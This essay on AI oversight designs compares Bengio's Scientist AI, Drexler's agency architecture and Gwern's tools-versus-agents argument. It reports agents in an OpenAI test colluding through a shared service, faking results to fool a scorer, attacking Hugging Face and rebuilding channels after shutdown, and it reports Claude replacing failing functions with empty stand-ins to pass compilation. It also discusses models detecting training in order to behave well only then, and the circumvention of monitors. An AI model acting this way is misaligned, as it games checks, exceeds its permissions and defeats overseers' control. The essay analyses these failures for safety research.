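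A deeper problem, known as eliciting latent knowledge, is that a network's outputs may not reflect what it represents internally. Bengio and colleagues reply that Scientist AI has to reason through explicit statements whose probabilities must be consistent, so a false explanation would usually create inconsistencies that training penalises. They accept that this only partly solves the problem, because a network might also represent information that it can't express in words.

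The posterior could include theories that fit the data but involve a hidden, malicious agent with its own plans. The paper argues that a posterior can include such a theory without itself being a malicious agent, and that people could find the theory by asking for explanations. The theory would also raise the estimates of harm and make the guardrail stricter. This works if the theory correctly predicts what the agent will do. A theory that matched all past data and was wrong only about future harms would get past the guardrail, and the theorem would not reveal the error because it defines safety in terms of the posterior.

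*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, argues that Bengio has not thought through what would happen if the project succeeded, and that Scientist AI would run into the same alignment failures as agentic AI. It also doubts that the method would work in practice or in theory, and sees a philosophical problem with an AI predicting the world without being able to model itself. The 2026 paper largely answers this last objection, since its Predictor does model the effects of its own released answers. The worry about success is harder to dismiss, because the paper says its guarantees don't prevent anyone from using the Predictor as part of an agent. Even if the Predictor is safe, a system built with it may not be.

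### What LawZero has built

LawZero had not published results from a working Scientist AI by late November 2026. Its research page then listed theoretical papers and one set of experiments on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it read one particular sentence, either by switching off some of its units (dropout) or by adding random noise. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. All the models could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from a few examples to tell the two kinds of disturbance apart.

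Developers have used dropout during training, so a model that can recognise it might know when it is being trained. The model could then behave well only in training, which is a reason to want a Predictor with nothing to gain from doing so. But the experiments don't test whether contextualisation works, whether a Predictor can compete with a language model, or how common dangerous Predictors are.

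LawZero now has much more money for such tests. It started with $30 million and just over a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. In July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core parts of Scientist AI at scale. In September the governments of Canada and Germany committed C$300 million, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a favourable article from November 2026, says that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and that Scientist AI will first be used to block harmful actions by other companies' AI systems.

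A demonstration could settle some engineering questions, such as whether software can reliably sort claims from facts, but it would reveal less about safety at high capability. Bengio told the press in 2025 that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. He hoped that an early demonstration would persuade governments, donors or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models. That training would be harder because the paper's plan is for the Predictor not to start from an existing language model, although experiments that adapt one could provide useful evidence. LawZero would therefore have to train a system from scratch, on data that nobody yet knows how to prepare, and keep up with agents that are already improving quickly.

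## Building large systems from components that check one another

Bengio and colleagues hope to build one component honest enough that people can use it to check everything else. Drexler proposes systems that would give good results even if nobody could trust any single component, a design he calls an *agency architecture*. He models it on human organisations, which have sent spacecraft to the Moon although no one in them understood the whole project.

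*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* divides a large project into four roles. Suppose a coastal city wants protection from floods for the next hundred years.

- *Proposing.* Several AI models compete to write plans. One suggests a sea wall, another restored marshes, and another moving the lowest streets inland. Other models criticise the plans, for example by showing that the wall would send water into the next town.
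- *Choosing.* The city council decides, while AI advisers compete to point out problems and explain the options.
- *Executing.* Specialised AI agents do separate pieces of work, such as surveying the seabed, designing one stretch of wall or buying stone, each with its own budget and deadline.
- *Overseeing.* Other systems track the spending, the schedule and any movement in the finished wall. They report to the council, which can change the plan.

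The council's goal is to keep the city dry, while the agent that buys stone has the much smaller goal of delivering a certain tonnage by March. Authority also starts with the council, which grants limited budgets and permissions and can revoke them. Drexler recommends fixed models that treat each job as new, so the project's memory would be in its surveys, contracts and monitoring reports, and it matters a great deal who is allowed to write in them.

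Drexler thinks the design provides *corrigibility*, a system's openness to correction by people, because any sensible plan includes steps for revising it. The plan is corrigible because the council can discard it, but the agents carrying it out are corrigible only if they stop when the council tells them to.

### Why the components might not collude

The planners, advisers and monitors could all conspire against the council. Drexler's answer to this worry begins by assuming that any component might be willing to deceive people. He recalls that Minsky urged him to publish the answer around 1990.

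Suppose the model that designed the wall has correctly predicted that it will fail but is trying to get the city to build it anyway. It can succeed only if every critic that spots the weakness fails to report it, and the advisers and monitors do too. But a critic scored on finding faults gets a higher score by reporting the weakness. If the designer can't contact the critics, can't identify them and gets only one attempt, it has no way to get them to withhold their findings.

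The chance that collusion succeeds depends heavily on how many systems must cooperate. If all of 20 critics must stay silent, and each does so 90 per cent of the time independently of the rest, the collusion succeeds about 12 per cent of the time. With 50 critics, it succeeds 0.5 per cent of the time. But if only half of the critics must stay silent, it almost always succeeds.

Drexler therefore expects collusion to be harder when there are many different systems rather than a few similar ones, when their objectives are opposed, when communication between them is restricted, and when they make a single decision rather than deal with each other repeatedly. He also thinks developers have ordinary reasons to prefer the safer arrangement, because competing proposals improve quality, varied critics catch errors, and fixed models give stable results. He considers the choices that would help collusion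 "unnecessary and often undesirable".

### How independent are the critics?

Critics can also all miss a flaw by honest mistake, without communicating. Suppose each of five critics misses 20 per cent of serious flaws. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss about 0.03 per cent of serious flaws (0.2⁵). If they always miss the same flaws, all five miss 20 per cent, and five critics catch no more than one would.

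Most of the benefit is lost if the critics all miss even a small share of the same flaws. Suppose one flaw in ten is invisible to all five critics, and each independently misses about 11 per cent of the rest. Each critic still misses 20 per cent overall, but 10 per cent of flaws get past all five, about 300 times as many as would get past independent critics. Adding fifty more critics with the same blind spot would barely reduce that number.

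Current language models share many mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, whereas random choice would give 33 per cent. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them on different designs.

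Shared mistakes distort criticism too. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the judge overrated weaker models because it counted shared mistakes as correct. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were wrong. A critic like that could reject the best plan for the sea wall because it lacked the ability to evaluate the plan.

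Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that AI judges also favour models that make mistakes like their own, even after allowing for accuracy. A judge from Alibaba's Qwen family accepted 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67 per cent of a Meta Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51 per cent to 41. They also found that different models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable, which is a problem for a design meant to work at a superintelligent level.

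In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares three models from different companies on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If critics' misses had a correlation of 0.77, entirely because of a shared blind spot, about 16 per cent of flaws would get past all five critics. At a correlation of 0.2, about 5 per cent would. These figures are only a rough guide, because missing a flaw isn't the same as misjudging a probability, but they suggest that adding a few human reviewers could help more than adding several models.

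*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), a test of 15 models, gives a more encouraging result for Drexler. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. The majority answer was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, because models that failed usually gave the same wrong answer. Drexler proposes using AI critics to raise objections for people to consider, rather than settling matters by vote, so one dissenting model can be enough.

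Someone still has to work out which objections are valid. If each of five independent critics also wrongly objected to 20 per cent of sound plans, 67 per cent of sound plans would draw at least one objection. The council would soon learn to ignore objections unless it could check them easily.

The best checks may therefore come from something other than another language model. Engineers can test a scale model of the wall in a wave tank. Drexler expects AI to write software together with mathematical proofs that it works, and a simple program that shares none of the AI's blind spots can check those proofs. These methods work well for walls and software, but less well for deciding whether to move people's homes.

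### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill, intending each to work alone in a sealed environment. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what the agents did instead. The three investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI.

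Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Agents looking for another way to pass found that they could leave messages in a shared internal service. Within a week, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

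Most of the messages were about cheating. The agents soon found a way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but they wrongly believed the automatic scorer would check how they got those answers. They spent days trying to fool a check that OpenAI had never switched on. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

LeCun's remark that the agents did as they were asked doesn't fit this evidence well. The agents often acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment, and Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent concluded that OpenAI had intended it.

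The table compares the incident with Drexler's six conditions.

| What helps collusion, according to Drexler | What happened in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Absent, since about 1,200 took part |
| Collusion can succeed without everyone | Present, since one agent refused to take part and the attack went on |
| Similar systems | Present, since one internal model did most of the work and the tasks were much alike |
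| Free communication | Absent by design, but the agents created it |
| Repeated decisions that others can see | Present, since the agents worked for days on a shared board |
| Common knowledge of all this | Largely present, since newcomers could read the board |

The agents involved were very similar. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that an unreleased internal model was the main source of the activity and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent. Similar systems can also reach the same idea separately. Two agents seem to have independently invented personal mailboxes within about five hours of each other.

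The large number of agents was the only factor that should have made collusion harder, and it didn't. In elementary game theory, which inspired Drexler's argument, large conspiracies are fragile because each member would rather let the others take the risks. Wijk and colleagues saw no such free-riding. Agents shared discoveries that were no use for their own tasks, and some gave up their chance of passing so that the others could learn something about the scorer. Drexler asks what conditions would make collusion a losing strategy for a self-interested system, but those conditions may not deter a system that helps its peers at its own expense.

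OpenAI traces this behaviour to training. It had trained models to work together through an official tool, but in rare cases they also learned to use unofficial channels, and training then reinforced that use. If OpenAI is right, developers could train the behaviour away, but they would have to either give up some of a team's usefulness or teach the agents exactly when to cooperate.

The incident doesn't refute Drexler's main claim, because OpenAI hadn't built anything like an agency architecture. No agent was assigned to criticise or report on another. Most of his conditions for collusion were present, and collusion followed, as he would have predicted.

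The incident does weaken his claim that developers will naturally choose the safer conditions. OpenAI had ordinary reasons for each risky choice. Companies run many copies of a model to measure it, use long runs to see what it can do, and use a shared service because it is convenient. The incident also shows that narrow channels are harder to build than to specify, since OpenAI intended to isolate the agents.

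### Did anyone check anyone?

The agents did restrain one another at least once. One found that it could email a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, and asked the others for consent. Another refused because it thought this would be social engineering (tricking people into giving access), and the first agent obeyed. The agent that refused was apparently the same one that had found the stolen credentials used in the attack, so a component can evidently be a good critic of one step while taking part in something worse.

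Refusing to join was much rarer. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent joined in. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered telling a human, and none that tried. Some of these thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it. The critic components in Drexler's design would have both the job of reporting and a way to do it. That is an advantage, but nobody has shown that critics made from the same model would report.

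On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the shared service as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew about, and the tests resumed on 7 July. A day later the agents had a new message board. In Drexler's terms, the overseeing systems had reported the problem, but the people with authority to act did not use it. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for responding had not understood the significance of the messages.

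OpenAI had also removed some of its usual checks to measure what the models could do. One of those checks is a separate model that reviews risky actions before an agent takes them. OpenAI later ran it on some records of the incident and says it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. This supports having one component check another, but OpenAI was testing its own product, and the agents hadn't been trying to get past it.

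Some of them were trying to deceive the scorer, which could also mislead a human reader. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained faked results, though all the fakes they noticed were small, obvious tests. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its own monitors see. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless the monitors read different logs from the ones OpenAI gave the investigators. Either way, an overseer needs a record that the components it watches can't alter.

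The investigation was also not fully independent. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. They had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse it.

### Can a system of non-agents be an agent?

Drexler writes in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that "no unified agent controls the whole" of a well-run institution. But the institution itself could be an agent. A company counts as one under Kenton and colleagues' definition, and it can adapt to its customers without one person directing everything.

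Real companies consist of people, who are already agents, so they can't show whether agency can come from parts that lack it. A hypothetical company made entirely of bounded services is a better test. One service forecasts sales and another orders stock. A third moves money each month to whichever product earned the most, and a fourth contests any legal ruling that would cost over $1 million. None of them has the task of keeping the company in business or making it grow. Yet if customers' tastes change, the company will change its products, and if a regulator tries to close it, the company will fight the decision in court. It would pursue profit and resist shutdown, which is what people feared from a single agent.

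The company's agency comes from the way results feed back into later choices. Shortening each component's job doesn't remove that feedback if memory is kept outside the components. The agents in the July incident had limited budgets, and the one that started the message board passed its notes to a successor as its budget ran down. The successor had a larger budget and gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. The project could therefore outlast any single member, but activity fell sharply when many agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at once on 12 July. The members were themselves agents, so the incident shows how a group can acquire a project that lasts longer than those of its members, but not how components that aren't agents can form an agent.

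In the flood project, feedback passes through the council. Monitors report that the wall is sinking, advisers suggest what to do, and the council may decide to spend more, try something else or give up. If the council approves whatever the advisers recommend, the project will work to keep the city dry as persistently as a single agent would, even over residents' objections.

Human organisations are also protected by staff who sometimes refuse orders, resign or talk to a journalist. Drexler counts it as an advantage that AI components can be steadier than people, "with their personal agendas and ambitions". But an employee who reports a fraud is also acting on a personal agenda. A city that replaced its engineers with obedient services would lose that protection, and would have to give another component or a person both the duty to object and the power to stop the work.

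## Whether transformative tasks need autonomy

A council that hears objections to every stretch of a sea wall will finish it later than one that lets an AI agent build it without waiting for objections to be heard. People can keep making the decisions if the delay is short, but if it is long, designs that keep people in charge may lose out to faster ones, however safe they are.

Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents would outcompete tools for two reasons. The first is that agents are worth more economically because they act without waiting for people. The second is that they also become more intelligent, because they can choose their own data, experiments and computations. The second claim is more ambitious, since it implies that a tool would be worse even for somebody who only wanted advice.

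### Waiting for people

People rarely want advice for its own sake. Gwern remarks that drivers who use Google Maps really want to be at their destination without having driven there, rather than to have good directions. A tool also leaves a person in the process, and that person soon becomes the slowest part and limits the speed of the whole, as in partly automated research. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

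The person may also stop adding anything. When people first played chess with computer partners, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, human players mostly picked from moves the program suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, players increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes just a slip of the mouse.

Anthropic has run into the same problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of the code, and that the company recognised this as a textbook case of Amdahl's law. Genewein and colleagues expect this to happen more widely. Any tasks that still required people would become bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them too.

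Drexler accepts the economic argument for what he calls tactical decisions, such as guiding a missile or trading shares in a fraction of a second. He expects competition to push people into handing those decisions to AI systems. He rejects the argument for strategy, where the stakes are higher, there is more time, and people may disagree about what would count as success. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for a person to choose from. People can take their time planning for situations that require fast action. The United States, for example, has spent decades planning and revising a nuclear strategy that provides for very fast retaliation.

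Drexler suggests that if something happened that no plan covered, a leader could scan a menu of options and make "a quick, gut choice". That preserves less control than it seems to, because someone who picks one of three options in ten seconds is trusting whatever system wrote the menu. Drexler is more convincing when he argues that such surprises would be rare, and that senior people seldom give up authority unless forced to.

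Drexler also argues that general agents with goals of their own offer "no compelling value", because people want particular results. Gwern could agree with nearly all of this. Gwern would call a program that trades shares without human approval an agent, while Drexler would call it a service with a bounded task. They disagree much more about how often people need to be involved than about whether useful systems need goals of their own.

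### The price of approval

Most of the work in a research project is neither tactical nor strategic in Drexler's sense. An agent analysing a batch of experiments may open files, run programs and correct its own errors thousands of times. These steps are less urgent than responding to a missile and too minor to deserve a director's attention.

Suppose a job takes 2,000 actions of two seconds each, or 67 minutes in all. If a person spends 30 seconds approving each action, approval adds 16.7 hours and the job takes 16 times as long. If a person instead reviews the work 20 times, for ten minutes each time, the reviews add 3.3 hours and the job takes four times as long. In general, human review lengthens a job by a factor of

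1 + *r*/(*k* × *a*)

where *r* is the time that one review takes, *k* is the number of actions between reviews, and *a* is the time that one action takes.

In the formula, the speed of the work matters as much as the speed of the reviewer. If a laboratory runs 20 experiments that take a week each, a ten-minute review before each one adds 3.3 hours to 20 weeks, or about 0.1 per cent, which is too little to make the laboratory fall behind a competitor. Approval causes a substantial delay mainly when the work takes place inside a computer, as much AI research does.

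Less frequent reviews are also shallower, because each one covers more actions. A reviewer with ten minutes for 100 actions can spend only six seconds on each. If the reviews come after the actions, they are too late to stop the agent from deleting the hospital's records. Occasional review therefore works best when the agent can't do anything irreversible between reviews, for example because it has only a copy of the records.

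Anthropic's figures show how the problem grows. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform at any given time. An automatic monitor checks every action before it takes effect, usually within seconds. Of more than a billion decisions that month, it blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. Another system examines the agents' activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 records a week for further review. People see about 50 of those.

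If people had spent 30 seconds approving each of a billion decisions, the work would have taken 8.3 million hours, or about 52,000 full-time reviewers working for the month. People can't realistically approve every action at that scale, so software has to do nearly all the checking. It therefore matters a great deal whether the monitor makes the same mistakes as the agents.

Drexler replies that people can guide and monitor basic research without taking part in each step. Monitors would follow how information and computing power move through the process and what the finished components can do. Anthropic's arrangement looks similar. But the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test that OpenAI meant to seal off. If the agents doing basic research can get out, their work can affect the world directly, and monitors that work at a human pace might notice an escape too late.

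### Does choosing make a system more intelligent?

Gwern supports the claim about intelligence with a short proof. An agent can always refrain from acting, so it can do anything a tool can do, and it will do better whenever an action would help. Gwern points out that the proof assumes the agent has enough experience to learn when actions are useless. The proof also compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, whereas developers have limited budgets. Gwern admits that systems that make more of their own choices are harder to build and can need much more computation to train.

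The better evidence is that a system can need far less data when it chooses the data itself. Suppose the hospital wants to know which of 1,000 doses of a drug is the lowest that kills cells in a dish, and every higher dose kills them too. Testing them all takes 1,000 tests. If the hospital tests the middle dose first, then the middle of the half that must contain the answer, and so on, it needs only about ten. Researchers call this *active learning*. In simple problems like this, the number of examples needed to reduce the error to ε falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

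Some skills are almost impossible to learn from data that nobody selected. A large collection of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a system that only studied the collection couldn't learn to pick anything up. A system that tries its best guess, sees what happens and tries again can improve. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, reached professional standard by predicting the moves in records of human games, and became superhuman after it began playing against itself.

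These advantages are real, but most don't require an autonomous agent. The procedure for finding the lethal dose is a few lines of code, and it makes human approval easier, because a person has ten tests to approve instead of 1,000. AlphaGo made its moves on a simulated board. Gwern even counts it as an action when a network selects which parts of its input to process most, as language models do through a mechanism called attention. In that sense a translation program constantly takes actions, but it only turns one text into another.

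Several other choices on Gwern's list, such as which examples to train on and how to arrange a network's layers, are part of development, so Drexler can answer much of the claim about intelligence by separating development from application. This separation doesn't address cases where a system in the middle of a task needs information that it can get only from the outside world, and needs it sooner than people could provide it.

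### Why long tasks need feedback

Long jobs often need such information because nobody can foresee everything that will go wrong. Suppose each of the 2,000 actions succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, mistakes are independent, and a single mistake ruins the job. Without correction, the job succeeds with probability 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or 13.5 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of success, the system would have to get each action right about 99.995 per cent of the time.

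Checking can achieve the same result without a better model. If the system tests the result of each action and repairs 95 per cent of its mistakes, only one action in 20,000 leaves an unrepaired mistake, and the job succeeds about 90 per cent of the time.

People can do some of the correcting. Suppose a reviewer examines each batch of 100 actions and has the system redo any batch that contains a fault. About 90 per cent of batches are sound at the first attempt, so a reviewer who never missed a fault would guarantee success, and the system would have to run about two extra batches. A reviewer who missed a fifth of the faulty batches would raise the chance of success from 13.5 to 66 per cent, which is still lower than with the automatic check.

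This calculation is simplified, because many real mistakes are harmless and a system that makes one mistake will often make it again. Still, it shows why an adviser that wrote out all 2,000 steps in advance would usually fail, even if it were very good at each of them. Someone or something has to try a step, look at the result and adjust.

Completing a task requires the ability to observe and act, and a test for when the task is finished, but not a goal that lasts beyond it. A program that edits code until the code compiles has nothing left to do after that. The program may still take a forbidden shortcut before then, so limiting its goal to the task removes only part of the danger.

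### Prediction and proof

AlphaFold, one of AI's best-known scientific successes, needed almost no autonomy. In 2020, Google DeepMind presented the version that made it famous. The program takes a protein's sequence of building blocks and predicts the shape the protein folds into. Finding that shape by experiment can take a laboratory months or years. The company later released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and two of its scientists shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

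AlphaFold doesn't run experiments or decide which proteins matter. It didn't need to, because it learned from protein shapes that laboratories had spent decades measuring. In a field without such data, somebody would first have to do the experiments, and Gwern's point about choosing them well would apply.

Mathematicians don't need laboratory measurements, and computers can check many of their results. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. A system may need feedback on thousands of failed attempts before it finds a proof, but a proof checker can provide that feedback on an isolated computer. A system that searches this way doesn't need an email account or a budget, and people can decide afterwards what to do with the results.

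Checking those results could still take a long time. At a week per manuscript, one referee would need nearly 14 years to check 722 of them. A Lean proof removes most of that work, though someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors.

Genewein and colleagues cite a comparable case in engineering, a system that evolved faster methods of multiplying matrices and better circuits for chips in production. Like Drexler's bridge designer, the system can search for a long time without a person, but it can only affect a list of candidate solutions.

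### Half a million lines in eleven days

An AI needs more freedom of action for large software projects. Bun is a program for running JavaScript, with over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves, and memory mistakes had caused many crashes. He wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many such mistakes, but he thought a small team would need a year to translate the 535,496 lines.

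*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did most of the rewrite in 11 days. Sumner works for Anthropic, which had bought Bun, so he isn't a neutral witness, but his account is unusually specific about what went wrong.

He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. After a trial on three files, he applied the method to all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy would write code, two others would look for faults, and another would apply the corrections. The reviewing copies saw only the changes, not the reasoning behind them, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong.

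At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and at first none of the code worked. The compiler reported around 16,000 errors, and Sumner's scripts divided them among the copies of Claude to fix. Once the program ran, the copies moved on to the failures in Bun's existing tests. Within two days of the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

The project added more than a million lines of code, too many for anyone to approve line by line. At 500 lines an hour, a person would need a working year just to read them. But Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading outputs and looking for problems. When he found one, he had Claude change the procedure that was producing the bad code, and seldom corrected the code by hand. The project fits well with Drexler's claim that people can guide fast work from outside the loop.

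The failures were familiar. About two minutes into the full run, copies of Claude began disrupting one another's work by running commands that set aside or discarded unsaved changes. Later, when its task was to get the code to compile, Claude replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours.

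An empty function satisfies the compiler, just as Claude 3.7's copied answers satisfied its tests. The reviewing copies caught many faults, but they were the same model as the writers and could have shared their blind spots. Bun also had a more independent check, a test suite with a million assertions. People had written the tests in another language, TypeScript, so the tests worked on the new version without translation. A port is unusually well specified because the old program shows what the new one should do, whereas a new scientific theory has nothing comparable to check it against.

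The new version of Bun is in wide use. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, searched his installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found the names of 563 Rust source files, including several from Bun. He concluded that the new version was running on millions of devices. This shows that it works well enough to ship, but doesn't establish whether it has fewer bugs than the old one.

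Security work has similar features. Genewein and colleagues cite an OpenAI project in which AI found and confirmed nearly a thousand weaknesses in the Linux operating system and drafted repairs. Each weakness would let a user with limited permissions gain more control of a computer. An agent can confirm such a weakness by exploiting it on a test machine, so it gets quick and reliable feedback. People still decide whether to apply the draft repairs, but the ability to exploit weaknesses is dangerous if the agent can reach a machine that isn't for testing.

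### AI that does AI research

AI research is the most important test, because automating it could speed up everything else. Anthropic says that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. On more than 90 per cent of the work, Claude either led or did large parts under close human direction.

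At a higher level of the scale, an AI would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use with nobody involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude had not reached this level in any of the work Anthropic measured.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. This is probably more reliable than asking staff for their impressions, which METR has found hard to calibrate, but the company is still assessing itself. Outsiders may soon be able to check the ratings, because Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to its employees'. Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't show whether Claude leads the most important quarter of the research or the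 most routine.

OpenAI's results suggest that occasional human help still matters. In September 2026 the company said it had built an "automated research intern", a system for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that over half of the system's successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed human intervention. Some interventions may have been trivial. Even if each took ten minutes, a few would add little to an eight-hour job, so this is good evidence that agents can accept help without losing most of their speed.

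Independent evidence is scarcer and less favorable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and newer models have since come out. Still, the results suggest that a lack of autonomy wasn't the main obstacle, because the agents had enough to do the engineering. Deciding what would count as a good answer may have been harder, and more autonomy doesn't obviously help with that.

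AI may have transformative effects before it becomes fully autonomous. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticises an Anthropic risk report for missing the possibility that AI research speeds up substantially before it is fully automated. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic has described a future in which people keep control of the direction while a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic thinks it is on that path.

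If so, people could automate much of research without building a system that runs a laboratory alone, but they would have little control over the work. If 100 people directed as much work as 100,000 workers produce, each would have about half a minute of an eight-hour day for each worker's output. They could set priorities and investigate a few alarming cases, but they would have to accept nearly everything else without checking it.

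### Does any task need open-ended goals?

The table compares the cases by how much the system did alone and what corrected it.

| Task | What the AI did without approval | Main source of correction | When the task ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting protein shapes | Calculated an answer | Measured shapes, during training | After each protein |
| Writing mathematical manuscripts | Produced results and many formal proofs | Proof checking, where available | When the manuscript was complete |
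| Porting Bun | Wrote, reviewed and tested code | Compiler, tests, other copies and Sumner | When the new version passed the tests |
| Work that Claude leads at Anthropic | Most of a task | Supervisors and automatic monitors | When the assigned task was complete |
| Kirgis and colleagues' research questions | All the engineering | The original authors, afterwards | When the agents submitted a result |

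Predicting protein shapes required no autonomy, and proving theorems requires none beyond a long search inside a computer. Porting Bun in 11 days instead of a year required a good deal of autonomy, because the useful information came from running the code and nobody could have approved each change in time. The same is true of much of the engineering in AI research. Gwern is therefore largely right that useful systems will act without waiting for people.

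Drexler is right that none of the tasks needed an open-ended goal. People chose each task, and each had an endpoint. But the evidence covers only what companies have tried, and none of these cases compared a bounded system with one free to pursue its own long-term aims.

A ten-year research programme is a more plausible candidate for a task that needs autonomy, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to require a system that persists through every setback. But human science gets much of its persistence from institutions. A team receives a three-year grant, reports its findings and has to persuade somebody to renew it. AI projects could work the same way, and by the formula for approval, even a month-long review every three years would add less than 3 per cent to the time taken. The work would lose some continuity, because a system that starts afresh has only its predecessor's notes, and good researchers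 rely on hunches they never write down. Nobody has measured how much this would matter for AI.

Defending a computer network is different because it has no natural end and can't wait for approval. Genewein and colleagues expect both attackers and defenders to use AI much more. A company could still give its defending agents a bounded job, such as blocking intrusions on one network for the next 24 hours with a fixed set of tools, and renew it every day. Telling the agents to make sure nobody ever breaks in would be far more dangerous, because it would give them a reason to disable possible attackers in advance and to resist being switched off. The same software could carry out either instruction, and a company that had just suffered a serious attack would be tempted to give the broader one.

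## Rules to keep capability and autonomy apart

The same software can do a bounded job or pursue an open-ended goal, so rules might be needed to keep developers to bounded systems, even if those would suffice for most purposes. The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes such rules in *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). He thinks the worst dangers come from systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He would severely restrict those systems and permit most systems that lack at least one of the three properties. He calls the permitted systems tools, but doesn't claim that they are all safe. He compares them to a chainsaw, which is dangerous but which people can manage more reliably than a pet tiger.

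The appendices to *Keep the Future Human* define each property. A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or "can easily be made to" do so. It is strong in generality if it can do a wide range of tasks, including ones it wasn't trained for. It is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. The number of strong properties determines the developer's duties, many of which involve a *safety case*, a documented argument that the system is safe enough.

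| Tier | System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use, possibly a safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing a bounded risk of major harm, with an off switch that nobody can remove |
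| RT-4 | Over a limit on computation | Prohibited | Prohibited |

AlphaFold, the protein-shape predictor, belongs in RT-1, because only its intelligence is strong.

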